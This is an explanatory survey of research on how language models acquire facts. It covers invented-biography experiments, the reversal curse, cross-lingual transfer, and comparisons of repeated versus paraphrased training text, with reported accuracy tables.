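One was *mixed training*, in which the model reads the questions about half of the people during pretraining instead of afterwards. Questions and answers made up 80% of the training tokens. With a single biography per person in the standard order, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, and 77.7% when Llama had written the biographies.

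The model learned in an odd order. It first memorised the answers for the people covered by its training questions, then learned those people's biographies, and only later learned the remaining biographies and how to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test. The order suggests that the questions taught the model to associate facts with names, and that it then stored the biographies the same way. Someone training a model on real documents has to write the questions first, which a later section discusses.

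In the other experiment, the researchers added 100,000 more people, whom they called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original people's biographies stayed the same, with one shuffled version per person. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities only, the model correctly answered 86.8% of the questions about the original people, up from 4.4% without the celebrities in pretraining. With biographies written by Llama, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The probes showed that the model now attached the original people's attributes more directly to their names.

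The extra text has to resemble the biographies the model is asked about. When the researchers replaced the celebrity biographies with books and Wikipedia articles, the model's English improved, but it did not get better at answering questions about the biographies. The gains were smaller when the two groups of biographies had different formats, for example when only the celebrities' sentences were in random order.

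Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a mechanism that would explain this kind of help. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on similar biographies, with new wording each time, and tested it on wordings it had not seen for each person. The model quickly learned which values are common, such as typical universities, then stopped improving for a long stretch, and finally learned which values belonged to which person. The stretch without improvement was longer when the biographies covered more people.

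During that flat stretch, the model was learning how to use *attention*, the mechanism that lets a language model weigh earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Early on, it attended mostly to the words that indicate the kind of attribute ("holds a degree in"), and its attention to the name grew only later. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using the attention patterns of a finished one, the flat stretch disappeared. Since the same patterns work for everybody, the model can plausibly learn them from people with many biographies and then use them on everyone else. Giving some people more biographies than others also shortened the flat stretch, though too much imbalance led to overfitting.

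### From invented biographies to pretrained models

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, repeated the biography experiment with 120,000 invented people and two newer model designs, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their test was easier in one respect because it involved no questions. They put a person's name in a biography sentence with wording that was new for that person, and checked whether the model completed the attribute.

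| Model and training text | First token right, trained wording | First token right, new wording | Whole attribute right, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, one biography | 95.8% | 15.4% | 2.7% |
| Pythia-160M, five biographies | 95.4% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, one biography | 96.2% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, five biographies | 95.8% | 95.1% | 83.4% |

The last column exaggerates the effect somewhat. With one biography per person, Pythia completed only 8.9% of whole attributes even in the wording it had trained on, so it had not memorised them well. First tokens make a fairer comparison, because all four models got about 96% of them right in the trained wording. On new wordings, the gap is still about 80 points.

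Wang and colleagues explain the gap with a mathematical analysis of a single-layer model. In their account, a model attends most to the tokens that narrow down the answer. When each person is described in only one wording, the words around a fact narrow it down more than they should. With several wordings, the same phrases occur with many more answers, so the model attends less to the phrases and more to the person's name. Attention patterns in the two full-sized models are consistent with this explanation, but the proof depends on heavy simplifications, including the assumption that one part of the model learns much faster than another.

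All of these models started from random weights and were trained on little besides biographies. Someone training a model on a manual starts with one already trained on a large part of the web, which includes many facts stated in different ways and many questions with answers. The celebrity result suggests that this earlier training should help a great deal, and it does help.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, continued the pretraining of Llama-2 on the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which were too recent for the model to know much about. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on each article ten times and the 70-billion version five times. Accuracy on questions about the films rose from 9.5% to 27.6% for the smaller model and from 17.2% to 41.7% for the larger. Fine-tuning on questions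 about other films then raised it to 30.3% and 46.4%. Without this training, but with the article included in the prompt, the models scored 72.2% and 78.2%.

So plain repetition does teach a pretrained model some extractable facts. Jiang and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising with more epochs as the loss on the articles fell towards zero, as long as the learning rate wasn't too high, but the models lost some of what they knew before. They suggest that Llama-2 does better than the biography models because it had already learned, from a mixture of documents and questions, how to retrieve facts from its weights. But the larger model still missed more than half of the answers after it had nearly memorised the text.

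One of their examples is the article on *Oppenheimer*, which credits Jennifer Lame with the editing in a sentence that doesn't name the film. To store the fact in a useful place, the model has to work out during training that "editing" means the editing of *Oppenheimer*. The pronouns in Anya's biography caused the same problem.

Chang and colleagues found a milder version of the effect when they inserted invented passages into OLMo's pretraining. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. Identical copies raised the probability of the target phrase more, even in reworded test sentences, but the model also forgot them faster. By step 2,000, both methods had raised the probability by about the same amount. Paraphrases almost closed the gap between results on test sentences copied from the passage and results on reworded ones. So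 identical copies do help with new wording in a model already trained on 500 billion tokens, at least when the reworded sentence ends in the same phrase as the original.

Larger models store more facts, but they also store more that they cannot recall without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues tested the open Gemma 3 models on their Wikipedia facts. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, had failed to encode 23%. But the share of facts that a model had encoded and could not recall without reasoning rose to as much as 40% in the larger models.

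Studies of how models learn facts in pretraining often conflict, even about the role of repetition, and a later section discusses Lee and colleagues' explanation. The biography experiments show what can go wrong when wording never varies, but they test this under worst-case conditions, so they are a poor basis for predicting how much paraphrasing would help a model pretrained on web text.

### Facts in reverse

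Varying the wording of a fact has a limit that pretraining doesn't remove. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a large pretrained model, on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, always putting the name before the description for one group of facts and after it for another. They then tested the model with new wordings in both orders.

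| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Part of the gap between the two same-order scores comes from the test, since a name is easier to match exactly than a description. In the reverse order, when the researchers gave the model a description, the correct name was no more likely than a random name from the training set. This was true for every size of GPT-3 they tried, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Adding other invented people whose facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that facts can be reversed, didn't help.

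Thirty paraphrases had no effect because all of them kept the name and the facts in the same order, though that number should be plenty by the standard of the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, confirmed the effect of order with models trained from scratch on varied biographies. When asked who was born on a given date in a given city, the models scored almost zero regardless of training method, unless the biographies also put the facts before the name.

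Next-token training teaches a model to predict text only from what comes before it. The sentence "The Ostrand 12 press runs on castor oil" trains the model to produce *castor* after *Ostrand 12*, but not to produce *Ostrand 12* after *castor oil*. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained on facts in one direction only, the part of the weights that would hold the reverse facts is zero.

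One natural way to test this explanation is with a model that also learns from the words on the right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, reached about 80% accuracy on a reverse task where Llama scored zero. But reading in both directions isn't enough by itself. In 2023 Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to guess hidden words from the text on both sides. It learned to extract birth dates and majors but mostly failed on the other attributes, even with varied biographies. The model tended to link a hidden word to the words most closely related to it, such as Bellevue to its state, instead of to the person.

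Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and with the word order reversed but names kept intact, and got much better results on reverse questions. Yet such training may not give the model a single fact that works both ways. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had learned to answer reverse questions through training with hidden words, and found signs of two separate entries, one for each direction. Reverse accuracy also required training in which the model had to predict the name itself. The training text therefore needs to include the reverse statement separately.

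It is less clear how much this matters for widely known facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it got 79% right. When they gave it a parent's name and asked for the famous child, it got 33%. GPT-4 may have been declining questions about private individuals, but base Llama models, which had not been trained to be cautious, showed the same kind of gap. The web mentions Tom Cruise's mother mostly in text about him, so her name rarely comes before his. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even trillions of training tokens can't solve this, because most things are mentioned so rarely that many facts about them will appear in only one order.

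Newer models do better on reverse questions about Wikipedia facts. Calderon and colleagues found that, without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Reverse multiple-choice questions were not clearly harder for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. They conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer.

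That conclusion may not apply to a private manual, because other web pages probably state some of the Wikipedia facts in the reverse order. Berglund and colleagues controlled every sentence about their invented people, and none stated the facts in reverse. If the manual always names the press before the oil, Berglund's result is more relevant.

Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when the original statement was in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models given facts in the prompt generally handled reversed questions and simple logical inferences better than models fine-tuned on the same facts. The fine-tuned models improved when their training text also included inferences that a model had drawn from the facts in its prompt.

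### Facts in another language

Translation rewords a text about as thoroughly as possible, and French translations helped in the biography experiment. But a model that has read a fact in one language may be nearly unable to use it in another. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by adding 2,048 invented facts to the pretraining of bilingual models. One was that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, always in varied wording, and the researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions in both languages.

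Raw accuracy would mix up how well a model learns in general with how well it transfers facts between languages. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line to accuracy in language A:

accuracy = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures to the fact in the two languages, and β_A and β_B are the accuracy gained per exposure in each. The transfer score, 100·β_B/β_A, is the value of an exposure in the other language as a percentage of the value of one in the same language, averaged over both directions.

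The score for English and Arabic was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters. By that measure, the model would need to read a fact about 11,000 times in Arabic to learn as much in English as it would from reading it 100 times in English. English and Russian scored 1.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9% on English and Arabic, so size helps a little. The straight line is a rough fit because each further exposure adds less than the one before, but no reasonable correction would make the 0.9% score large.

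Languages differ in grammar, script and much else, so the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token IDs. The transfer score was −2.6%, which is zero within the noise. The 7-billion-parameter model did no better (−1.5%). Forcing matching tokens in the two copies to share half of their internal representation raised the score to 82.7%, but with a 20% share it was only 8.6%.

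Different tokens are therefore enough to make a model learn the same fact separately in two alphabets, and it doesn't discover by itself that the two versions mean the same thing. French probably helped in the biographies because it has the same alphabet as English and spells the names of people, companies and most cities the same way, so the tokens that matter most for a fact are often identical in both versions. Gaber and colleagues did not test French, and the researchers who did reported only a rough figure of 40%.

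Gaber's team then replaced every Arabic word with an English equivalent from a dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The English–Arabic score rose from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same change raised the Russian score from 1.9% to 23.3%. When they scrambled the dictionary so that the English words had the wrong meanings, the Arabic score fell to 3.0%. Spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%. Shared tokens help only if they mean the same thing in both languages, and even then most of the benefit of an exposure is lost.

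Today's large models were trained on far more text in far more languages than these, and nobody has measured their transfer with this method. Still, the result suggests that a model trained on a company's English manuals may fail to answer questions about them correctly in Arabic. It would be safer to include Arabic versions in the training text and to test the model in Arabic as well.

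## Repeated text against paraphrased text on small corpora

Several teams have compared repetition with paraphrasing in models that, unlike the biography models, were already pretrained on much of the web. They trained one copy of a model on the original text of a small corpus and another on paraphrases of it, then tested both with closed-book questions about the documents. The effect of training on the original text has ranged from a clear drop in performance to a large improvement. The copies trained on paraphrases have nearly always done better, partly because they usually receive more training.

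### How a paraphrased corpus is made

A language model normally writes the paraphrases. The trainer sends it each document with an instruction (a *prompt*) to reword it, and collects as many versions as needed. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 reword passages from Wikipedia ten times each without losing any information.

Later teams wrote more detailed prompts. Yang and colleagues used three. With the easy prompt, the model rewrites an article in words a toddler would understand, with the medium prompt in the style of Wikipedia, and with the hard prompt in terse language for scholars. For the page about the press, the easy version might be "The Ostrand 12 is a big press. It uses castor oil." The hard version might be "Castor oil constitutes the operating fluid of the Ostrand 12 press." The hard version puts the oil before the press, which would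 help with reverse questions, but the prompts don't require that order. They do require the model to keep the article's title.

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, used ten prompts to make 100 versions of each document with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. One prompt replaces words with synonyms, another changes verb tenses, and another brings out minor details. Three reorder whole sentences by shuffling them, working backwards from the end, or starting in the middle. Reordering helped a great deal in the biographies, so these three may matter more than the synonym prompt, but the team reports results only for all ten prompts together.

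A model asked twice for the same paraphrase gives different texts only if it picks its words with some randomness, which a setting called *temperature* controls. Suppose the model gives *runs* a probability of 0.6 as the next token, *works* 0.3 and *operates* 0.1. At a temperature of 1.0, it picks each token at those rates. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, so *runs* comes up 78% of the time and *operates* only 2%. At zero, the model always picks *runs*, and ten requests give ten identical paraphrases. Yang's team used a temperature of 1.0, as did Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*.

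The model that writes the paraphrases may still drop or invent facts, whatever the prompt says. To check for dropped facts, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a 70-billion-parameter model judge whether each piece of rewritten text contained the answer to any of 100 test questions. After about 75 pieces per document, the rewrites covered most of the questions, whichever method had produced them, so a fact missing from one paraphrase usually appears in another.

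*Knowledge-Instruct* also tested how much information was lost when a model extracted lists of facts from documents, a check that a trainer could easily apply to paraphrases. GPT-4o answered the test questions first with the original documents and then with only the lists. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% on one set of documents and from 99.0% to 97.1% on another, so the lists had lost little of the information needed to answer the questions.

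Invented facts are harder to detect automatically. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis that extends the earlier study, reports a manual check of 150 sentences of synthetic text about the source articles. About half of the sentences were opinion or interpretation, and the source supported 94% of the rest. That text discussed the articles more freely than a paraphrase does, so plain paraphrases probably contain fewer errors. The thesis also found that only 0.5% of the eight-token sequences in the paraphrases appeared in the source article, so the writing model had changed the wording.

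Paraphrases can also help in choosing training settings. In 2023, Ovadia's team held out two paraphrases each of 240 passages per topic for this purpose. Low loss on an unseen paraphrase is better evidence that the model has learned the content than low loss on the original, which it may have memorised.

Finally, the trainer decides what other data to include. Yang and colleagues drew 10% of their batches from general data. Lin and colleagues did the same, but found it wasn't strictly necessary, and accuracy on one test was a couple of points higher without it. Abonizio and colleagues kept the original documents in the training set alongside the rewrites. After training on documents, the *Knowledge-Instruct* team trained on 10,000 general instructions and answers, because further next-token training had left their models bad at holding a conversation.

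The model that writes the paraphrases doesn't need to be much stronger than the model being trained. Abonizio and colleagues had GPT-4o write one set of paraphrases and Llama 2, the 7-billion-parameter model they were training, write another. With a single paraphrasing prompt, the two sets worked about equally well. This matters because GPT-4o might have added information about the events from its own training data, whereas Llama 2 could only reword the text it was given.

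### Two cases where repetition lowered the score

Yang and colleagues built their test from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The corpus has 265 articles and short books, from journalism to science fiction, averaging about 5,000 tokens each. It comes with 4,609 four-option questions. Many made sense only with the text open ("What does the author think about ..."), so the team added the title and author to each question.

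The texts are obscure enough that a model can't have learned much about them from the web. GPT-4 answered 51.3% of the questions correctly from memory and 86.1% with the relevant article in its prompt. Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, got 39.49% right from memory, against 25% for guessing. After continued pretraining on the 1.3 million tokens of original text, it got fewer right.

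The researchers chose four epochs and 10% general data by tuning both on separate validation questions, so this was not simply a badly chosen setting. Four epochs is light training compared with the other experiments. With 16 passages of 2,048 tokens in each batch, one pass over the corpus takes about 40 weight updates, so the four epochs took roughly 160.

Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Stories and magazine articles are a narrower kind of text than the web, so training heavily on them may damage the model's general command of English. The corpus also states each fact in only one way, so the model may learn little that it can use in answers, for reasons such as the reversal curse. The lack of variety can explain why the score didn't rise above about 39.49%, but not why it fell. Some loss of general ability would explain the fall, though a difference of a point or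 so could also be chance, even with 4,609 questions.

Two other results in the thesis fit the idea of general damage. After further training the models to follow instructions, the team asked them to summarise the articles from memory. In longer summaries, the model trained on the original text added false claims but hardly any more of the important true ones. The team also repeated the main experiment on a smaller corpus of 15 Coursera lecture transcripts, totalling 124,000 tokens. Models trained on only a few million tokens of synthetic text often failed to follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt, so the team couldn't tell which option the models had chosen. A model that fails to follow the examples will score lower on such a test even if it remembers the lectures.

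The clearest case of damage comes from a 2023 study by Ovadia and colleagues. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after their models' training data ended. They had GPT-4 write 910 four-option questions and checked them by hand. Llama 2 7B scored 35.3% before training on the original articles and 21.9% afterward, below the 25% expected from guessing.

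Failing to learn about the events would not by itself make a model do worse than before. The team also tested the models with a search program that added a relevant passage to the prompt. With the passage, Llama 2 scored 58.5% before this training and only 32.6% after training on the original text. So the training had damaged its ability to use information in its prompt, or to answer questions in this format at all. Training on paraphrases did far less damage, and that model scored 52.0% with the passage and 39.2% without it.

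The same original text did not make the other two models in the study worse. Mistral 7B went from 48.1% to 50.4%, which could be chance, and Orca 2, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on worked answers, went from 45.6% to 51.1%. Orca 2 is closely related to the model that got much worse, so the articles alone can't explain the drop, and the training settings and the model's earlier training must matter too.

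### Cases where repetition raised the score

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions collected because models tended to get them wrong. They did the same with the companies' financial disclosures behind FinanceBench, where some questions need only a fact from the document and others need calculation or reasoning. A stronger model graded the answers.

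*Knowledge-Instruct* uses two sets of documents that differ in how new their facts are to the models. The first covers 23 invented companies. GPT-4o wrote a profile, a product catalogue and a financial report for each, and the team tested models on 690 questions about them. The second has 1,935 questions on rarely visited Wikipedia pages, which the models had probably read before, though not often. A third test, MultiHop-RAG, uses real news stories and questions that require combining facts from several of them. The models gave free-form answers, and a grader counted only fully correct ones.

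The table puts these results next to those from Ovadia and colleagues' multiple-choice test. All figures are percentages of correct answers without the documents.

| Test and model | Untrained | Original text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA pages, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 15.9 | 25.7 |
| FinanceBench, all questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 10.5 | 17.6 |
| FinanceBench, fact-finding questions only, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 18.4 | 43.9 |
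| Recent events (multiple choice), Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 |
| Recent events (multiple choice), Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Recent events (multiple choice), Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 |
| Invented companies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.0 | 4.2 | 17.7 |
| Invented companies, Phi-4 14B | 1.2 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| Rarely visited Wikipedia pages, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 13.2 | 40.5 | 49.2 |
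| Rarely visited Wikipedia pages, Phi-4 14B | 5.0 | 31.8 | 32.7 |
| News, several stories per question, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 22.4 | 45.0 | 41.2 |
| News, several stories per question, Phi-4 14B | 26.5 | 33.4 | 36.7 |

Training on the original text raised the score in eleven of the twelve rows. Paraphrases beat the original text in every row except the news test with Llama 3.1, where they scored about four points lower.

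Repetition also helped in other experiments. *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024) describes training Vicuna, a chat version of Llama 2, for 12 epochs on the original documents of four datasets. The share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 10.0% to 16.7% on Wikipedia passages, from 16.2% to 19.0% on news, from 1.9% to 13.4% on 2024 films and from 1.7% to 11.0% on 2024 events. A looser measure, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, rose by 6 to 26 points. Abonizio and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and got what they call modest gains from just two passes over the original text. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with film articles, ten passes nearly tripled the accuracy of the smaller Llama 2.

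So it is wrong to say flatly that repetition doesn't improve recall. Two things explain much of the variation in results.

One factor in how well repeated text works is whether the model has seen the facts before. In *Knowledge-Instruct*, training on the original text added about 27 points for both models on the rarely visited Wikipedia pages, but only 4 and 8 points on the invented companies. The team thinks this is because the models had seen the Wikipedia facts in pretraining. A few more passes may then be enough to make a weakly stored fact available, which is easier than storing a new one. The 10,000 additional instructions probably don't explain the gain, because training Llama 3.1 on them alone slightly lowered its score on a general trivia test.

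This also affects how to read Lin's SimpleQA result. The team chose questions with Wikipedia sources partly because every mainstream model has been trained on those pages several times, so the rise from 7.4% to 15.9% may come mostly from strengthening facts the model had already seen. A private manual is more like the invented companies, where even a model trained on 100 paraphrases of each document missed more than four in five questions.

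The other is the kind of test. A model that scores 0% on free-form questions about an invented company can't score any lower, so the test can't show whether training has damaged it. Scores on multiple-choice tests start above 25%, so they have room to fall. Both of the falls above came from multiple-choice tests, while the tests on which repetition looked most useful mostly started near zero. The same training could plausibly teach a model a few new facts and weaken its general ability, raising its free-form score while lowering its multiple-choice score.

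### Different wording or more training?

Paraphrases usually give the model more text as well as more varied text. In Abonizio and colleagues' experiment, every model trained for two epochs. Training on the original articles alone covered each article twice and took about 30 weight updates. Adding 40 rewrites of each article raised this to 82 exposures to its content and about 1,200 updates. The higher accuracy with rewrites could come from the new wordings, the 80 extra exposures, or both.

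The researchers trained for two epochs because that worked best in preliminary trials, which suggests that extra passes over the same text were not a good substitute for paraphrases. But they don't say whether those trials used the original articles or the larger sets. Yang and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. Their model saw the original articles four times, and they generated 38 million tokens of paraphrases, enough for about 29 versions of the corpus.

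Lin and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects, because they trained every model for the same number of steps. Each run took 20,000 steps, with 128 passages of 4,096 tokens at each step. That is about 10.5 billion tokens in all, of which 90% came from the documents or their paraphrases. The paraphrase run went through its 3.5 billion words about twice, while the run on the original text repeated the same pages far more often.

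The team doesn't give the number of passes, but it can be estimated. The pages for SimpleQA make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia's six million articles, or about 6,000 pages. If these average 2,000 tokens, the model read each page nearly 800 times. If they average 10,000 tokens, it read each about 160 times. Paraphrases beat repetition (25.7% against 15.9%) with the same amount of training, so varied wording must account for at least part of their advantage.

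However, the figures for repetition may be too low. The team tested each model every 2,000 steps and reported the best result. By the first test, a model trained on the original pages had read them 16 to 80 times, on the same assumptions. As the next section describes, another experiment found that accuracy can collapse after about 20 exposures to identical text. If that happened here, accuracy may have peaked before the first test. Reporting only the best result also hides any later decline, so the table can't show whether the hundreds of further passes did harm.

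The gap on FinanceBench is harder to explain in this way. On the fact-finding questions, paraphrases scored 43.9% and repetition 18.4%, so repetition would need an untested early peak more than twice as high as its reported best to close the gap. But even paraphrases reached only about half the accuracy of the untrained model with the relevant document in its prompt, which was 84.7%.

### How many versions are enough

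In the *Knowledge-Instruct* study, accuracy on the invented companies rose as the team added paraphrases and began to level off at about three. These were paraphrases of single facts, so the result may not apply to rewrites of whole documents. The team had a model list the people, places, products and other entities in each document, list every fact about each of them, and then reword each fact up to five times. A simple template turned each version into an instruction and its answer, such as "Tell me a fact about" the entity, followed by the fact.

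The procedure produced a good deal of repetition even before paraphrasing. The list for the agricultural start-up states that Eleanor Hawthorne and her daughter founded it in 2015, while the list for Hawthorne includes separate sentences stating that she co-founded it in 2015 and that she founded it in Palo Alto. These sentences give the same relation in both directions, and each one names its subject. Three paraphrases of each sentence therefore give many more than three wordings of the underlying fact. When the team used Llama to extract the facts, Llama often listed the same fact again in different words, which the team thinks worked as extra paraphrasing.

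Accuracy kept rising for longer with whole documents. Abonizio and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 rewrites of each news article, and accuracy on the 468 test questions rose at each step. They say a model should need only one or two versions of a small piece of information, and they see the need for 20 as a sign that language models learn inefficiently. Because each extra rewrite also added training, their results don't separate the benefit of more rewrites from the benefit of more exposures.

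Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, report a similar gain from using more than a handful of rewrites. They trained Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on texts written from 200 Wikipedia passages and tested it on 974 questions about the passages. Accuracy was 58.2% with 5 texts per passage, the number used in an earlier study, and 70.7% with 27. The texts include implications of the passages as well as rewordings, so the result probably overstates the gain from plain paraphrases.

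Lin and colleagues carried paraphrasing much further, to 3.5 billion words, or about 580,000 for each SimpleQA page. Accuracy levelled off early, while it kept improving for longer with other kinds of rewriting. The check on 100 questions showed that the paraphrases still contained the answers, so missing facts can't explain the plateau.

A more likely reason is that paraphrases of the same page resemble each other. Lin and colleagues measured this with *self-BLEU*, a score for how many short word sequences a text shares with the other texts written from the same source. Paraphrases scored high even when there were only a few of them. This is compatible with the finding in Yang's thesis that paraphrases share few long sequences with the original, because a rewrite can differ a lot from the original and still resemble other rewrites, especially when the same model wrote them from the same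 prompt.

Most of the gain from using several prompts in Abonizio and colleagues' experiment came from the question-and-answer format. They compared a single paraphrasing prompt with a set of four, made up of the easy, medium and hard styles and one that turns the article into questions and answers. The set of four did clearly better, but when they left out the questions and answers, the three remaining styles did about as well as the single prompt. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for their conclusion that several prompts work better than one.

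Some of that gain may also be an artefact of the test, because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and one set of the training questions. The researchers checked that no question appeared in both, but questions the same model writes about the same article may still be very similar. When Llama 2 wrote the training text instead, removing the question-and-answer prompt reduced accuracy by less.

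## How changed wording delays overfitting, and when it makes no difference

In the experiments on small corpora, paraphrases beat repeated text by 1 to 25 points, except in one case where repeated text did better. Much of this variation is probably due to how intensively each team trained on its documents. Paraphrasing adds little when the model sees each document only a few times among plenty of general data, because repeating the same text then does little harm. But if the model sees each document many times with little other data in the batch, it soon stops learning anything useful from the same text.

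### What each further pass does

On the first pass over the manual, the model gives *castor* a probability of 0.02 after "The Ostrand 12 press runs on". Training then raises the model's score for *castor*. With cross-entropy loss, the size of that push equals one minus the probability of the correct token. It starts at 0.98, drops to 0.20 once the probability reaches 0.80, and is down to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. If the manual repeats word for word, training probably goes like this:

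1. The text before *castor* is identical every time, so the model can predict the word from any part of it: the name of the press, the words "runs on", or the previous sentence.
2. Training strengthens whichever of these cues lowers the loss fastest. A long, exact run of words is an excellent cue, because only one word ever follows it.
3. As the probability of *castor* nears 1, the push fades. If the name contributed little to the prediction by then, later passes will hardly change that.
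4. The small pushes that remain make the model still more certain of the manual's own phrasing. When a similar phrase turns up in new text with a different ending, the model is confidently wrong. A token with a probability of 0.001 costs 6.9 in loss, against 3.0 for one with a probability of 0.05, so the held-out loss rises.

Suppose the next pass has "Fill the Ostrand 12 with castor oil" and the one after that "Operators of the Ostrand 12 should buy castor oil". The words "runs on" no longer help, so the loss on *castor* jumps and the gradient is large again. The name of the press comes before *castor* in all three sentences, so a link between the name and the oil lowers the loss every time, while a link from any one phrase lowers it only when that phrase appears.

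If this is right, new wording delays overfitting by keeping the loss away from zero, and it also ties the fact to its subject, which makes the fact easier to extract. General data might delay overfitting too, but it would not tie castor oil to the press.

The size of each training update can be derived with calculus, and many teams have measured the rise in held-out loss. The only direct evidence that varied wording links a fact to a person's name comes from small models trained on invented biographies. Probes of those models found the employer linked to the name only when the text varied. For a large pretrained model trained on a manual, the link is a conjecture that researchers infer from test scores.

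Xu and colleagues proved a version of the argument for a toy model in which each training sequence has a part specific to that passage, a part that carries a general pattern, and a token to predict from the two. With little data and a lot of training, ordinary next-token training can reach its lowest loss by relying almost entirely on the passage-specific part. Randomly hiding tokens reduces that reliance and improves predictions on new sequences. The proof shows that this shortcut is possible, though real text doesn't divide so neatly into these parts.

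Lee and colleagues compared the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training, and found that paraphrases had changed them more than repeats of the original. This is expected if the loss on paraphrases stays higher, but a larger change in the weights doesn't necessarily mean the model learned more. They suspect that some of the change comes from adapting to differences in vocabulary. The model's test results levelled off by about the 50th step, but its weights kept changing after that.

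### Twenty exposures against forty

Lee's team also made the clearest measurement of the delay, using OLMo-2, a family of open models. They put six documents into every batch of 64 passages and filled the rest with general data. One copy of the 7-billion-parameter model got the original text each time, while another cycled through the original and nine paraphrases. During training, the team tracked the log-probability each copy gave to the answers to the inference probes, which ask for something the document doesn't state outright.

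With the original text, the log-probability rose for about 20 exposures, then levelled off and fell sharply. With the paraphrases, it kept rising until about 40 exposures and didn't fall sharply afterwards.

That is a smaller extension than the number of versions might suggest. After 40 exposures, the second model had read each of its ten versions only four times. If exact repeats alone caused overfitting, ten versions should have delayed it until about 200 exposures. But the paraphrases were similar to one another. GPT-4.1 wrote them one paragraph at a time and was told to keep headings, names, equations and technical terms, so they kept the paragraph order and much of the distinctive vocabulary. Paraphrases of this kind also change sentence order very little, and in the biographies, shuffling sentences had helped more than rewording them.

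The collapse is in log-probability, which can fall because a model has become overconfident, even if few of its answers change. A trainer who watched the curve would stop at 20 exposures, so paraphrases would add only what the model gains between 20 and 40 exposures, which is less than the gap at the end of the run.

Model size also matters. Paraphrases helped at 7 billion parameters and above but were slightly harmful at 1 billion. A likely reason is that a small model learns less from each exposure and has fewer parameters for memorising, so it may still be learning from the original wording when a larger model has started to overfit. Changing the wording would then only slow its learning. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

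On factual probes, which restate a single sentence of the source, paraphrases also helped the larger models when batches were small. This may be because a sentence in a document often doesn't name its subject. In one example, the source says that "the added constraint" keeps a model from drifting too far, while the probe also names the paper and says that the constraint is part of a reinforcement-learning objective. A model that has memorised only the source sentence may not connect it with the paper's title, just as it may not connect "it uses castor oil" with the Ostrand 12.

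### More general data in each batch

Lee's team then repeated the experiment with the same documents but larger batches, so each batch contained more general data. Six documents of average length would fill about 13% of a batch of 64 passages and about 3% of a batch of 256.

On inference probes, the model trained on the original text became steadily more stable as batch size grew, while the results of the model trained on paraphrases hardly changed. By a batch size of 256, the original-text model had nearly caught up. Lee and colleagues conclude that paraphrases helped by preventing a decline that large batches also prevent, so using both adds little. They say the general data probably suppresses overfitting, but they did not measure this.

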